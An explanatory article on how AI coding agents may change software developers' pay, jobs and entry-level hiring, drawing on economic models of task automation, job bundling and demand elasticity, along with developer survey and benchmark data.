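# Automation, scarce human skill and wages in software work

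## What it means for a programmer's skill to be scarce

Programmers design, write, test and maintain software. For several decades employers competed for people who could write working code, and the work paid well. In *Coding After Coders*, the journalist Clive Thompson recalled that a halfway competent programmer could expect a job for life. AI tools can now write code from a description in ordinary language, and in 2026 some programmers barely type code at all. Economists and programmers disagree about how this affects wages. Some expect cheap machine-written code to push programmers' pay down. Others argue that once machines supply the code, whatever skill people still supply will become scarce, and employers will pay more for it.

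The argument that automation makes human skill more valuable is older than the current tools. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, was trying out an early data-analysis feature of ChatGPT when he wrote that "My time becomes more valuable, not less", because he could leave the rote work to the software. O'Reilly's *Fearing the Wrong Thing* cites his remark and expresses the hope that programmers will likewise get more time with their customers. An opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) made a similar but more general claim: "The more automation there is, the more people value a human's touch." Its example was coffee, which people still buy from baristas although home machines make it easily. Mollick meant the work he still did himself, while the columnist meant the company of another person, so evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

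### Three versions of the claim

In one version, the scarce skill is writing code by hand. The programmer and essayist Anil Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, describes people who spent decades learning the quirks of particular processors and browsers so that their programs would run fast or read elegantly. With AI tools, Dash writes, the job becomes describing software and testing what comes back. *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, an essay in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, similarly observes that coding took years to learn and that AI already does it faster with similar results. If fewer people keep up the practice, the ability will become rare, but Dash does not predict higher pay for those who have it. Dash expects employers to cut the people who write standard business code for a living, and expects the devoted crafters to survive, perhaps,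 in a job they no longer recognise.

A more common version concerns the work left over once AI writes the code. A job is the bundle of tasks, such as writing a test, that one worker does for pay, and the remaining tasks are those that people still do when the job is partly automated. For a developer these include deciding what to build, choosing a design, reviewing the machine's output and answering for failures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives an example from the company's own laboratory, where agents write much of the code and run experiments while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A remaining task can become a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the value of everything else in the job. Fiona Fung, who leads the teams behind Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, thinks this has happened to checking. Gradient Institute's *The massive change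 in how software is produced* quotes her as saying that "coding is no longer the bottleneck" and that the open question is how a team stays confident that what it releases is correct.

Hand-done skill is any ability a person exercises without the machine doing the task, whether typing code or judging a design.

In the remaining version of scarcity, human presence is part of what is sold. In *What will be scarce?*, the Chicago economist Alex Imas uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose buyers value the human provider, such as those of teachers, nurses, therapists, clergy and guides. Software fits this group awkwardly. People who use a payroll program rarely know who wrote it, and Imas describes this separation of product from maker as the mark of a commodity. There are exceptions, such as a client who wants a consultant she knows in the room when a system fails, but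 she is buying attention and trust, and the consultant may use as much AI as anyone else.

### Why rarity alone raises no wage

A skill is scarce in the economic sense when few people can supply it relative to the demand for it, so a rare skill that nobody wants is not scarce. Almost nobody today can work a Comptometer, the key-driven mechanical calculator that offices in the 1920s hired trained operators to run, but the skill earns nothing because no office wants its sums done that way. Communications of the ACM's *The last solo programmers* describes these operators' fate as one that programming should avoid. It also gives the opposite case of Cobol, a programming language from 1959. Fewer people are learning Cobol, but many working systems still run on it, so someone has to be able to read it.

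Demand for a developer's work comes from demand for software. If programs become cheap enough that customers order many more of them, firms may need more human work in total even though each program needs less. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price.

Pay also depends on how many other people can do the work, so even a vital task can pay modestly if plenty can do it. Fung says designers and product managers on her team now contribute code alongside the engineers. Dash expects other firms to go further and hand AI-assisted coding to product staff on lower salaries. Whether reviewing and directing agents turns out to be a scarce skill therefore depends partly on how much of a programmer's training it requires.

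Scarcity also depends on how well a machine can replace the programmer. Suppose an agent can build a feature for $20, with a 5% chance of a mistake that costs $10,000 to repair. The employer's expected cost is $520, so a person who never makes that mistake can charge up to $520 for the same feature. If a better agent cuts the chance of the mistake to 0.5%, the most that person can charge drops to $70, even though just as many people have the skill and their work is as good as before.

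Economists call a tool a substitute for a worker if it does the work instead, and a complement if it raises the value of what the worker does. A coding agent can be both. It substitutes for a developer at writing a routine function, and it may complement the same developer at design, since a good design now leads to a finished product sooner. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts disagree mainly about which effect is larger. *Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI* takes the pessimistic side, arguing that work can keep its value to other people and still lose its price if it is not scarce, so AI may cut a worker's salary without taking the job.

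### Pay, jobs, total wages and entry

People who say that scarcity "protects wages" may be referring to any of four outcomes: hourly pay, the number of developers with jobs, the total wages paid to developers (which combines the first two), or whether people without experience can still get a first job.

Hourly pay, the number of jobs and total wages can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical firm might employ 100 developers for 2,000 hours a year each at $60 an hour, a wage bill of $12 million. If it buys coding agents, keeps 70 developers and raises their pay to $75 an hour, hourly pay rises 25%, the number of jobs falls 30%, and total wages fall to $10.5 million. An advocate of the scarcity argument could correctly cite the higher pay, and a critic could correctly cite the lost jobs and lower total wages.

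Average pay can also mislead. If the 30 people who left were the youngest and lowest paid, the firm's average would have risen even if nobody got a raise. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted. Beginners also matter because the experienced reviewers of 2036 have to learn the work first. A firm that stops hiring juniors may get skilled work cheaply for years before it runs short of people to promote.

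### What the job consists of

Writing new code was never most of a developer's work. O'Reilly's *On Technique* notes that every professional soon learns that maintaining old code takes up the larger part. Developers also find out what users need, decide how the parts of a system should fit together, test changes, review colleagues' work, release new versions and keep them running. *When code becomes cheap, engineering becomes governance* says that before coding agents, a good day might yield a few dozen lines of production code after hours of thinking, debugging and rewriting. Gradient Institute compares code to a paragraph and production software to a public service that thousands of people rely on. Such a service must be secure and maintainable by people who did not write it.

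Researchers often measure an occupation's AI exposure, which is an estimate of how much of its work current AI could do or people already use AI for. Software development scores high on most such measures. A high score does not show whether the tools are substitutes or complements for programmers' skill, so it cannot by itself predict whether pay will rise or fall.

### Coding tools from 2021 to late 2026

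GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code, previewed its Copilot assistant in 2021. Copilot suggested the rest of a line or a short block as the programmer typed, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it. From late 2022, programmers could also describe a problem to a chatbot such as ChatGPT and copy the answer into their files. With both kinds of tool, a person still had to add each piece of code to the program.

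A coding agent takes a written request, edits many files, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again until the program works. The person delegates the task and reviews the result. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and in May GitHub and OpenAI introduced agents that could take on whole assignments. Gradient Institute dates the turning point to November 2025, when developers found that Claude Code, running the new model Claude Opus 4.5, could fairly reliably build software fit for real use. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the best models solved about a third of the problems in mid-2024 and about 95% two years later.

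Developers adopted AI tools quickly. In the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 44% of developers used them in 2023 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026 (Stack Overflow, *Agents on a leash*, 2026). In a separate survey of 7,258 web developers, summarised in Askayo's *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), respondents said AI generated 56% of their code on average, double the figure of a year earlier. All these figures are self-reported by volunteers. Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample, and its question about AI tools changed in 2026 (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026).

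Developers still use AI much more for some tasks than for others. Among those who use it, 67% have it write code in areas they know and 61% have it debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

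Tests of the newest models point to the same gap between checkable work and judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a human expert would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026 this length had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also gave models more open-ended work. It asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, 2026: *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

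Figures from real workplaces are lower than the benchmark results. OpenAI reported that month that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with task lengths projected from benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as what OpenAI measured in-house. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried models on its own staff's regular work, which includes graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65% of the requirements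 on average in October. In a November round with newer models, none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). A model can therefore do most of a job's tasks without being able to do the whole job.

### Why the date of a study matters

The tools change faster than researchers can publish. Early in 2026, the best model on METR's software tests could finish, about half the time, tasks that take a person five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026), reports that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours. The uncertainty range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but few would doubt that the successor was better. An experiment from 2023 measured line completion or chat. METR's own 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked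 19% more slowly with AI, tested tools from the start of that year, before agents had matured. Both are still good evidence about the tools they tested, but weak evidence about agents that finish whole tasks. Wage records also lag, because employers revise salaries and hiring plans months or years after they adopt a tool.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the scarcity claim, but they measure different things. Economic models show what would happen to pay and jobs under stated assumptions, within one job or across the whole software market, but they cannot establish that the assumptions hold. Histories of mechanised crafts cover real workers over decades, in trades that may resemble programming only loosely. Tests with buyers measure the craft premium, the extra amount people pay because a person made the thing, and spending data track where money goes as households grow richer; both are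 more relevant to human presence than to code. Experiments and company studies of AI coding tools measure speed and output, which can rise without workers receiving any of the gain. Payroll and official records count jobs, including beginners' jobs, and pay records track what employers offer or pay. Both kinds of record can fail to show why jobs or pay changed, since interest rates and earlier over-hiring also affect the market for developers.

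## Models of a job in which some tasks are automated

Economists usually study automation by breaking a job into tasks and asking which of them a machine can do. In the standard version, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out in 2019, machines displace people from some tasks, new tasks appear that people do better, and cheaper production may raise demand for the product. This approach shows which tasks a technology might apply to. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, warns against going further by crossing those tasks off a list and treating what remains as a smaller version of the same job. He was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. A developer who could fill her whole day with that 10% would produce ten times as much software.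 Amodei's remark leaves open what an employer would pay her and how many developers it would keep.

Both depend on how much the remaining work is worth, how many people can do it, and whether an employer can separate it from the rest of the job. Economists have built models around each of these factors.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product needs several steps, and a failure at any one of them ruins the whole, so making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor of MIT, who applied this idea to automation in 2015. Autor argued that when computers make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining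 human steps become more valuable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a single job. In their model, the value of the output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. A machine can take over a task and do it at a given quality, and the worker then spends the freed time on her remaining tasks. They call this the focus mechanism. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and so gives more care to strategy.

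This illustration uses invented numbers. A developer's job has three tasks: specifying a feature, coding it and checking it. The quality of her work on each task is three times the share of her time she spends on it. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality *m* and, for now, costs nothing.

A developer who specifies, codes and checks by hand spends a third of her time on each task, reaches quality 1 on all three, and produces 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over coding at quality *m*, she spends half her time on each of the other two tasks and reaches quality 1.5 on both, so output is 1.5 × 1.5 × *m*, or 2.25*m*. Even a machine that codes half as well as she did (*m* = 0.5) raises output from 1 to 1.125, because she now specifies and checks better. If the machine also takes over checking at quality *m*, she puts all her time into specifying and reaches quality 3, so output is 3*m*².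 If the machine does everything, output is *m*³.

To keep her on the last task, an employer would pay at most the difference between those two amounts, which is 3*m*² − *m*³ = *m*²(3 − *m*).

| Machine quality *m* | Output with the worker on one task | Output with full automation | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.75 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 15.625 | 3.125 |
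| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

Her contribution doubles as the machine improves from 1 to 2, then falls to zero by the time the machine reaches 3. A better machine raises the value of whatever she multiplies, which is the *m*² part of the formula, but it also narrows her lead on the task she has kept, which is the (3 − *m*) part. The rising value matters more at first, and the narrowing lead matters more later. A developer whose pay has risen for two years as agents improved could therefore be anywhere on the way up, including just before the peak.

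Her share of the output falls throughout. It is two thirds when *m* is 1 and one third when *m* is 2, although the amount she adds has doubled. *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the paper as another sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. Gans and Goldfarb's abstract supports a narrower conclusion, that labour income can rise under partial automation, which is possible even when a worker receives a smaller share of the total.

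The value she adds is also only an upper limit on her pay. Suppose *m* is 2, so that she adds 4, and many other people could specify features equally well and would earn 1 in other work. Competition among them keeps pay close to 1, and the remaining 3 goes to the employer or its customers. She can bargain for close to 4 only if few others can do that task.

Once machines cost money, firms may adopt them in jumps. Suppose each machine costs 4 units of output and *m* is 2. One machine gives an output of 4.5 less a cost of 4, which leaves 0.5, less than the 1 the worker produces by hand. Two machines give 12 less 8, which leaves 4. A firm that tried one machine at a time would reject both. If *m* rose gradually, the firm would use no machines until *m* reached about 1.7, and would then bring in two at once. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, too, quality improves smoothly but firms adopt machines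 in bundles. A software team might similarly get little from a coding agent until it also has automatic checks on the agent's work, and then reorganise quickly. A few years of little change in employment records would therefore be weak evidence that no larger change will follow.

Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that the usual exposure indices overstate job losses where tasks are complements, because they add up the risk to each task as if the tasks were independent. Two occupations with the same average exposure can have very different prospects if one of them includes a bottleneck task that machines cannot do.

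Some evidence suggests that software work has this structure. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, firms would raise their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. The two are therefore hard to swap, as the O-ring model requires. This estimate does not show whether developers or their employers collect the gain.

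Much of the argument depends on the assumption that freed time turns into better work. Suppose that in the illustration extra time stops helping once her quality reaches 1.5. With one task left, output is 1.5*m*², and she adds *m*²(1.5 − *m*). Her contribution now peaks at 0.5, when *m* is 1, and falls to zero when *m* reaches 1.5. She also reaches her best quality in half a day, so the employer can give her two products and let a colleague go. The model's optimistic result applies mainly to design decisions that improve with a week of thought, not to those that are as good after an hour.

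Workers also may not be able to move their effort so easily. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), which surveys models of this type, finds only one earlier paper in which moving effort between tasks is difficult but possible, rather than effortless or impossible. Developers are probably in that middle position, since someone who has spent ten years coding can learn to interview customers but will not be good at it straight away. Gans adds that an engineer who no longer has to do documentation and routine debugging because of AI may spend the time polishing a tool she enjoys working on, which does nothing for the bottleneck.

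### The expertise model

The O-ring model puts a value on the last human task but doesn't explain how many people can do it. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with who can do each task. It defines expertise as a worker's ability to do specific tasks, and it ranks all tasks on a single scale from easy to hard. A worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. An occupation combines tasks of different levels, and everyone in it must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Each occupation also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that need no training and that machines never take over.

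In the model, machines automate tasks in order of difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an occupation's hardest task is at 0.6, machines take over only its supporting tasks until they reach that level. Each worker produces more and no new people qualify for the job, so pay rises. Once machines pass 0.6, only generic tasks remain and anyone can do the job. Pay drops at once to the level of other unskilled work, and employment jumps as new people come in.

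Real occupations lose tasks in a less orderly way, so Autor and Thompson use a simpler rule for their empirical work. If automation removes a job's easier tasks, the remaining tasks require more expertise on average, so pay rises and employment falls because fewer people qualify. If it removes the harder tasks, the average expertise required goes down, pay falls, and employment rises. These changes are all relative to other occupations.

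The main example is two clerical jobs that computers changed heavily. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Software took over much of that work, and the clerks kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks used to compute prices and check stock against specifications. Software took over those tasks too, leaving the clerks with counting, stocking and weighing.

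| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks: number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: number employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Stock and inventory clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

If hours per worker stayed the same, the total wages of accounting clerks fell by about 5%, even though the clerks who remained earned much more per hour. The total wages of inventory clerks more than doubled, although their average pay fell. If developers followed the same pattern as accounting clerks, the profession would be smaller and its members better paid.

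#### How they tested it

Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations covering almost the whole US civilian workforce, using census data on pay and employment for 1980 and 2018. They took descriptions of each occupation's tasks from a 1977 government handbook and the database that had replaced it by 2018. They used a language model to help match tasks by meaning across the two sources and identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained.

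Autor and Thompson measured expertise by vocabulary. People in a trade coin words for things that outsiders seldom discuss, so a task description that needs such words probably describes specialised work. A word scores high if it is rare and confined to particular subjects. "Luminance" appears about once in ten million words of American school reading, nearly a thousand times less often than "color". "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it indicates less expertise than "elasticity", which usually points to economics. They averaged the word scores within each task, then the task scores within each occupation.

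The scores track pay, although the method sounds crude. Occupations one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and about 36% more in 2018. As predicted, when an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its hourly pay rose by nearly 2% and its employment fell by about 5%, relative to other occupations. Apart from changes in expertise, occupations whose list of tasks grew by 10% gained about 3% in pay and 14% in employment. This second result gives developers some hope regardless of expertise, provided that directing agents adds new tasks faster than the agents remove old ones.

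These are correlations. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost every routine task it had in 1977. They used routine tasks because computers were taking them over everywhere. Pay rose in occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it.

The employment half of that test is much weaker. In the full sample, predicted expertise has almost no relation to employment. A relation appears only when they leave out four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators and three groups of machine operators, in offices, textiles and metalworking. They exclude these occupations because the model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. But a pessimist about programming would say that telephone operators are the right comparison, and the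 model does not apply to an occupation that disappears.

The finding about pay also has limits. On their own, changes in expertise account for less than 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. Some of the gain could come from changes in who works in an occupation, because the data are not precise enough to separate these from raises for the people already there. The data stop in 2018, before any of the current coding tools existed.

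Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the 31% drop in accounting clerks' employment, which is that clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The model excludes this by assuming that demand is elastic, meaning that customers buy proportionately more of a service when it gets cheaper. If demand for the clerks' work was limited, the drop does not show that qualified people were scarce.

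Autor and Thompson also hold the supply of expertise fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two. Over ten years, high pay draws people into training, and whether the wage premium lasts depends on how long the training takes.

### Is writing code the expert part of a developer's job?

The expertise model gives opposite forecasts for software developers depending on whether coding requires more or less expertise than the rest of their work. Programmers disagree about which is true.

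Many experienced engineers regard coding as the easier part. Kellan Elliott-McCrea, who entered the industry in the early days of the web, titled an essay "Code has always been the easy part" (quoted in Willison, 2026). On this view, the hard work lies in the remaining tasks, such as design. If agents take over the coding, they remove the supporting tasks, as accounting software did. The job becomes harder on average, fewer people can do it, and those who can are paid more. The model also implies fewer developers relative to other occupations, which people who make this argument mention less often.

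The other answer is that coding was the skill that kept everyone else out of software work. A product manager with a good idea had to wait for an engineer. Once coding is automated, much of the remaining work is describing what the software should do and noticing when it does something else, which plenty of people in an ordinary company can do to some degree. The model predicts entrants like these when a job loses its hardest task, and the product managers who write code on Fung's team and the cheaper product staff Dash foresees are examples. In this case pay falls and the number of people making software rises.

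Autor and Thompson's measure is poorly suited to settling this question because, as they note, it understates expertise in technical occupations, where specialised tasks are often described in common words such as "analyze", "test" and "develop". For developers, it would probably rate a task that names a programming language as expert and a task such as working out what users need as easy, regardless of how much expertise each requires.

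Both answers are probably right for different developers. Someone who turns detailed written requests into standard business screens has no harder task left to do once an agent does the coding. Someone responsible for a payments system still has the harder task of judging whether a change is safe, which takes knowledge that until now people have acquired largely by writing code. The model treats both as members of one occupation, software developers, whose average pay could stay almost unchanged even if pay for the two kinds of work moved in opposite directions.

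The division need not follow seniority either. Willison also quoted findings from a retreat on the future of software engineering, held by the consultancy Thoughtworks in early 2026. Participants thought that junior developers were better with AI tools than their seniors. They worried most about mid-level engineers hired during the previous decade's boom, who make up the bulk of the industry and may never have learned the fundamentals. If that is correct, considerably fewer people are qualified for the harder remaining work than are now employed as developers. These findings are the participants' opinions, not measurements.

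AI also doesn't fit well on a single scale of difficulty. In Autor and Thompson's model, machines automate easy tasks before hard ones, and difficulty is measured by how much training people need. Coding agents do some things that take people years to learn, but mishandle vague requests that a new colleague would ask about. Autor and Thompson say the general structure of their model allows automation in any order, but the steady rise in pay followed by a drop comes from the easy-to-hard version. If agents take over the hardest task first and leave several middling ones, developers' pay could drop without rising first.

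### When an employer can split the job

Both models so far assume that the remaining tasks stay together as one person's job. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. The employer can let AI assist a person who still does the whole job, or have AI do its task alone and pay a person to do the other. The second option saves money on the automated task but adds the cost of fitting the two halves of the work back together.

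Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature costs $60 when a developer with AI assistance does all of it. An agent could do the coding alone for $5, and a person who only specified and approved the feature would cost $40. Splitting the job this way saves $15 per feature, so the employer will do it if the resulting misunderstandings cost less than that. Garicano and his co-authors call a job's bundle of tasks weak if separating them is cheap and strong if it is expensive. In a weak bundle, the human job narrows, and workers lose out if customers will not buy much more of the cheaper product. In a strong bundle, AI raises the quality of the work, and the worker still sells the whole service and keeps her share of the revenue.

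The model does not specify what makes separating tasks expensive. Garicano gives three reasons in *The task is not the job*, on his blog Silicon Continent, and the first is unpredictable demand. If nobody can tell in advance which requests will be routine, handing them back and forth between AI and people becomes costly. He cites a Chinese customer service firm that has used a specialised model for two years and still keeps human agents, because constant switching would cost too much. Software support has the same difficulty, since a misaligned button that a user reports sometimes turns out to come from a fault in the database.

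The second source is that doing one task can make a person better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. The parallel claim for developers is that writing a system's code teaches them enough about it to review changes. If so, separating the two tasks makes reviewers worse over time, though the damage may take years to show and a firm under pressure to cut costs could easily miss it.

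The third is joint responsibility. When AI drafts something, a person signs it and the result fails, it is hard to tell whose contribution was at fault, and banks, regulators and clients want someone who will answer for it. Garicano contrasts accountants, who sign audits and can be held legally liable, with bookkeeping clerks. US government forecasters expect the number of accountants and auditors to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of clerks to fall by 6%. Few developers sign anything comparable to an audit, so joint responsibility gives most software jobs less protection.

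Garicano's clerks belong to the same occupation whose pay rose by 39% in Autor and Thompson's data. The two accounts are compatible because a weak bundle can lose most of its routine work and many of its workers while the few who still do the difficult tasks earn more per hour. Garicano reports a similar pattern for travel agents after online booking. Calling a bundle weak is therefore a forecast about the size of the job and the workers' share of revenue, not about the hourly pay of those who remain.

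Software work has features of both weakly and strongly bundled jobs. The industry has spent decades making work easy to divide, with written tickets, fixed interfaces between components, and automatic tests that check whether a piece does what it should. These practices make it easier to give a piece to an agent. Gans expects job boundaries in software to move quickly, as firms separate oversight, contact with clients and technical execution. But tasks are very strongly bundled in old systems with little documentation, where only the person who maintains a strange piece of code knows why it exists.

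Garicano considers splitting jobs into separate tasks a greater danger to pay than automation itself. According to a summary of his July 2026 talk, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), when coordination becomes easy, AI takes over more of the tasks and leaves only "shells" of the old jobs. More people can fill these, so workers lose the extra pay they earned for coordinating the tasks. An AI that became good at coordinating work could thus reduce developers' pay without getting better at coding.

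The model has only two tasks, and the analyst has to supply the cost of splitting them. Garicano and his co-authors give persuasive examples of strong and weak bundles, but examples chosen after the event are a poor test, because it is tempting to call a bundle strong when the job has survived. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is still little direct evidence on how AI changes the mix of tasks within real projects.

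#### Agents that do several steps in a row

Coding agents change the calculation in another way, because they carry out a run of steps before anyone looks at the result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a person who checks only the last step of a run, so checking takes about the same effort however long the run is. Adding a step saves a handover, and the only drawback is a somewhat lower chance that the whole run succeeds.

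A developer could do each of three coding steps by hand in eight minutes. An agent gets each step right nine times out of ten, and she needs ten minutes to check its work, whether it has done one step or all three. If the attempt failed, the agent starts again. For a single step, she would spend about 11 minutes checking on average, counting repeat attempts, so she is faster doing that step herself. If the agent does all three steps in one run, it succeeds about 73% of the time, and she spends about 14 minutes checking on average instead of 24 minutes working. She therefore saves time by giving the agent all three steps together, even though she would be faster at each one separately.

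Demirer, Horton and colleagues found patterns in data on AI use that fit this account. AI tends to do adjacent steps together, and the same kind of step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do. The US occupational database does not record the order of steps, so for some of these tests they had a language model work it out. They got similar results from business processes that practitioners had documented.

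In the model, a developer whose other steps are automated is left with the final check. According to the paper, a firm might give that check to a single worker with less skill than the people who used to do the steps. That works only if checking is easier than doing the steps. It often is when an automatic test can show that a program gives the right answer, but often isn't when the question is whether a design will cause trouble in three years. The model also does not predict whether jobs get broader or narrower. AI removes skill requirements from the tasks people keep, which makes a broad job cheaper to fill, but it also makes it cheaper to divide the work among several people.

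### How protecting the senior job can remove the junior one

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models a labour market in which firms decide how to group tasks into jobs. The hardest task in a job sets its wage, so the firm pays that wage for time spent on the easy tasks too. Giving an easy task to a lower-paid worker also has a cost, because that worker has to reconstruct what the first already knew. Firms draw the boundary between jobs where these two costs balance.

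Suppose a senior developer earns $120 an hour and a junior earns $50 (the figures are again invented). A routine change takes the senior an hour and costs $120. The junior needs an extra 48 minutes to learn the background, so the same change costs $90, and the firm gives it to the junior. AI can make handing work over more attractive without automating anything. If a tool that explains the existing code cuts those 48 minutes to ten, the junior's cost falls to about $58.

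Now suppose an agent makes the change, and an engineer directs it and checks the result. This takes the junior 20 minutes, which costs about $17. The senior knows the system and needs only ten minutes, but that costs $20, so the junior narrowly keeps the work. If the firm then decides that only senior engineers may approve what agents write, the senior takes over every routine change at an extra cost of about $3 each, and the junior has nothing left to do. In one of the outcomes Gans derives, keeping a top job's bundle of tasks intact in this way removes the less expert role that used to do the automated task.

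A strong bundle therefore protects the worker who holds it. Accountability, knowledge of the system and the need for judgment all favour experienced developers, and they are also reasons not to give work to junior ones, so they can support senior pay while making first jobs harder to get. In an interview with Mounk, Garicano accepted that there were some signs of falling employment among junior workers in the most exposed occupations, but added that economists still dispute how much of the fall the pandemic explains.

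Gans's results also depend on how the machine fits into the work. A machine with standardised connections tends to split a job, because anyone can hand it a task and collect the result, whereas one that needs its operator's knowledge of the surroundings tends to widen a job, at least for jobs below the top. Coding agents have been moving between these two kinds, since they can now read a whole project themselves but still depend on someone to explain what the customer meant.

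In an earlier version of the paper, Gans explains that when firms regroup tasks, a skill that had no effect on the old wage can become the main influence on the new one, and the skill that used to set the wage can stop affecting it. A study that treats "software developer" as the same job from 2022 to 2026 may therefore be wrong even about whether AI raised or lowered pay.

Gans assumes a competitive market in which firms group tasks to keep costs down. The model leaves out the reason many firms give for employing juniors, that some of them become seniors. A firm that valued this would pay the extra cost of giving routine changes to beginners. It would also risk losing them, once they were good, to a competitor that had trained nobody.

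## Models of the whole market for software work

Models of a single job usually assume that the firm can sell whatever its developers produce. But when developers everywhere produce more, software gets cheaper, and the number of developers the industry needs depends on how much more software customers buy. Over a decade or two, it also depends on how many people learn the work. Economists have modeled both effects, and also a more distant future in which machines can do every part of the job.

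### How much more software customers would buy

In *programming deflation*, the programmer Kent Beck describes two ways cheaper code could affect the number of programmers. It could reduce the number because each program needs less human work, and could increase it because programs that nobody would have paid for before become worth writing. Economists call the second effect Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. The price elasticity of demand determines which effect is larger.

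If each developer produces twice as much and the price of software halves, customers buy 2^ε times as much software, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit now takes half the labour, so the total labour needed changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity of demand | Software bought | Developers needed at unchanged pay | Pay if the number of developers cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
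| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | −50% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | +26% |

In the last column, nobody can enter or leave the market, so pay changes until firms want to hire exactly as many developers as there are. Real markets fall between the last two columns. With an elasticity of 1.5, the benefit could be 41% more jobs at the old pay, 26% higher pay for the same people, or some of each. The longer it takes to train new developers, the more of the benefit goes into pay.

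This arithmetic assumes that doubling output halves the price, which is true only if developers' wages are the whole cost and competition makes firms pass on the saving. If wages are 60% of the price and the rest pays for hosting, sales and customer support, doubling each developer's output cuts the price by only 30%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the industry would then need 15% fewer developers, and it would take an elasticity of about 1.9 to keep them all. AI Frontiers' guest commentary *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives a more extreme example from farming. Machines have cut the farm price of corn to about 10 cents a pound. A one-pound bag of corn chips still costs about $4 because transport, processing and shops take a lot of labour, so even free corn would barely change the price of the chips.

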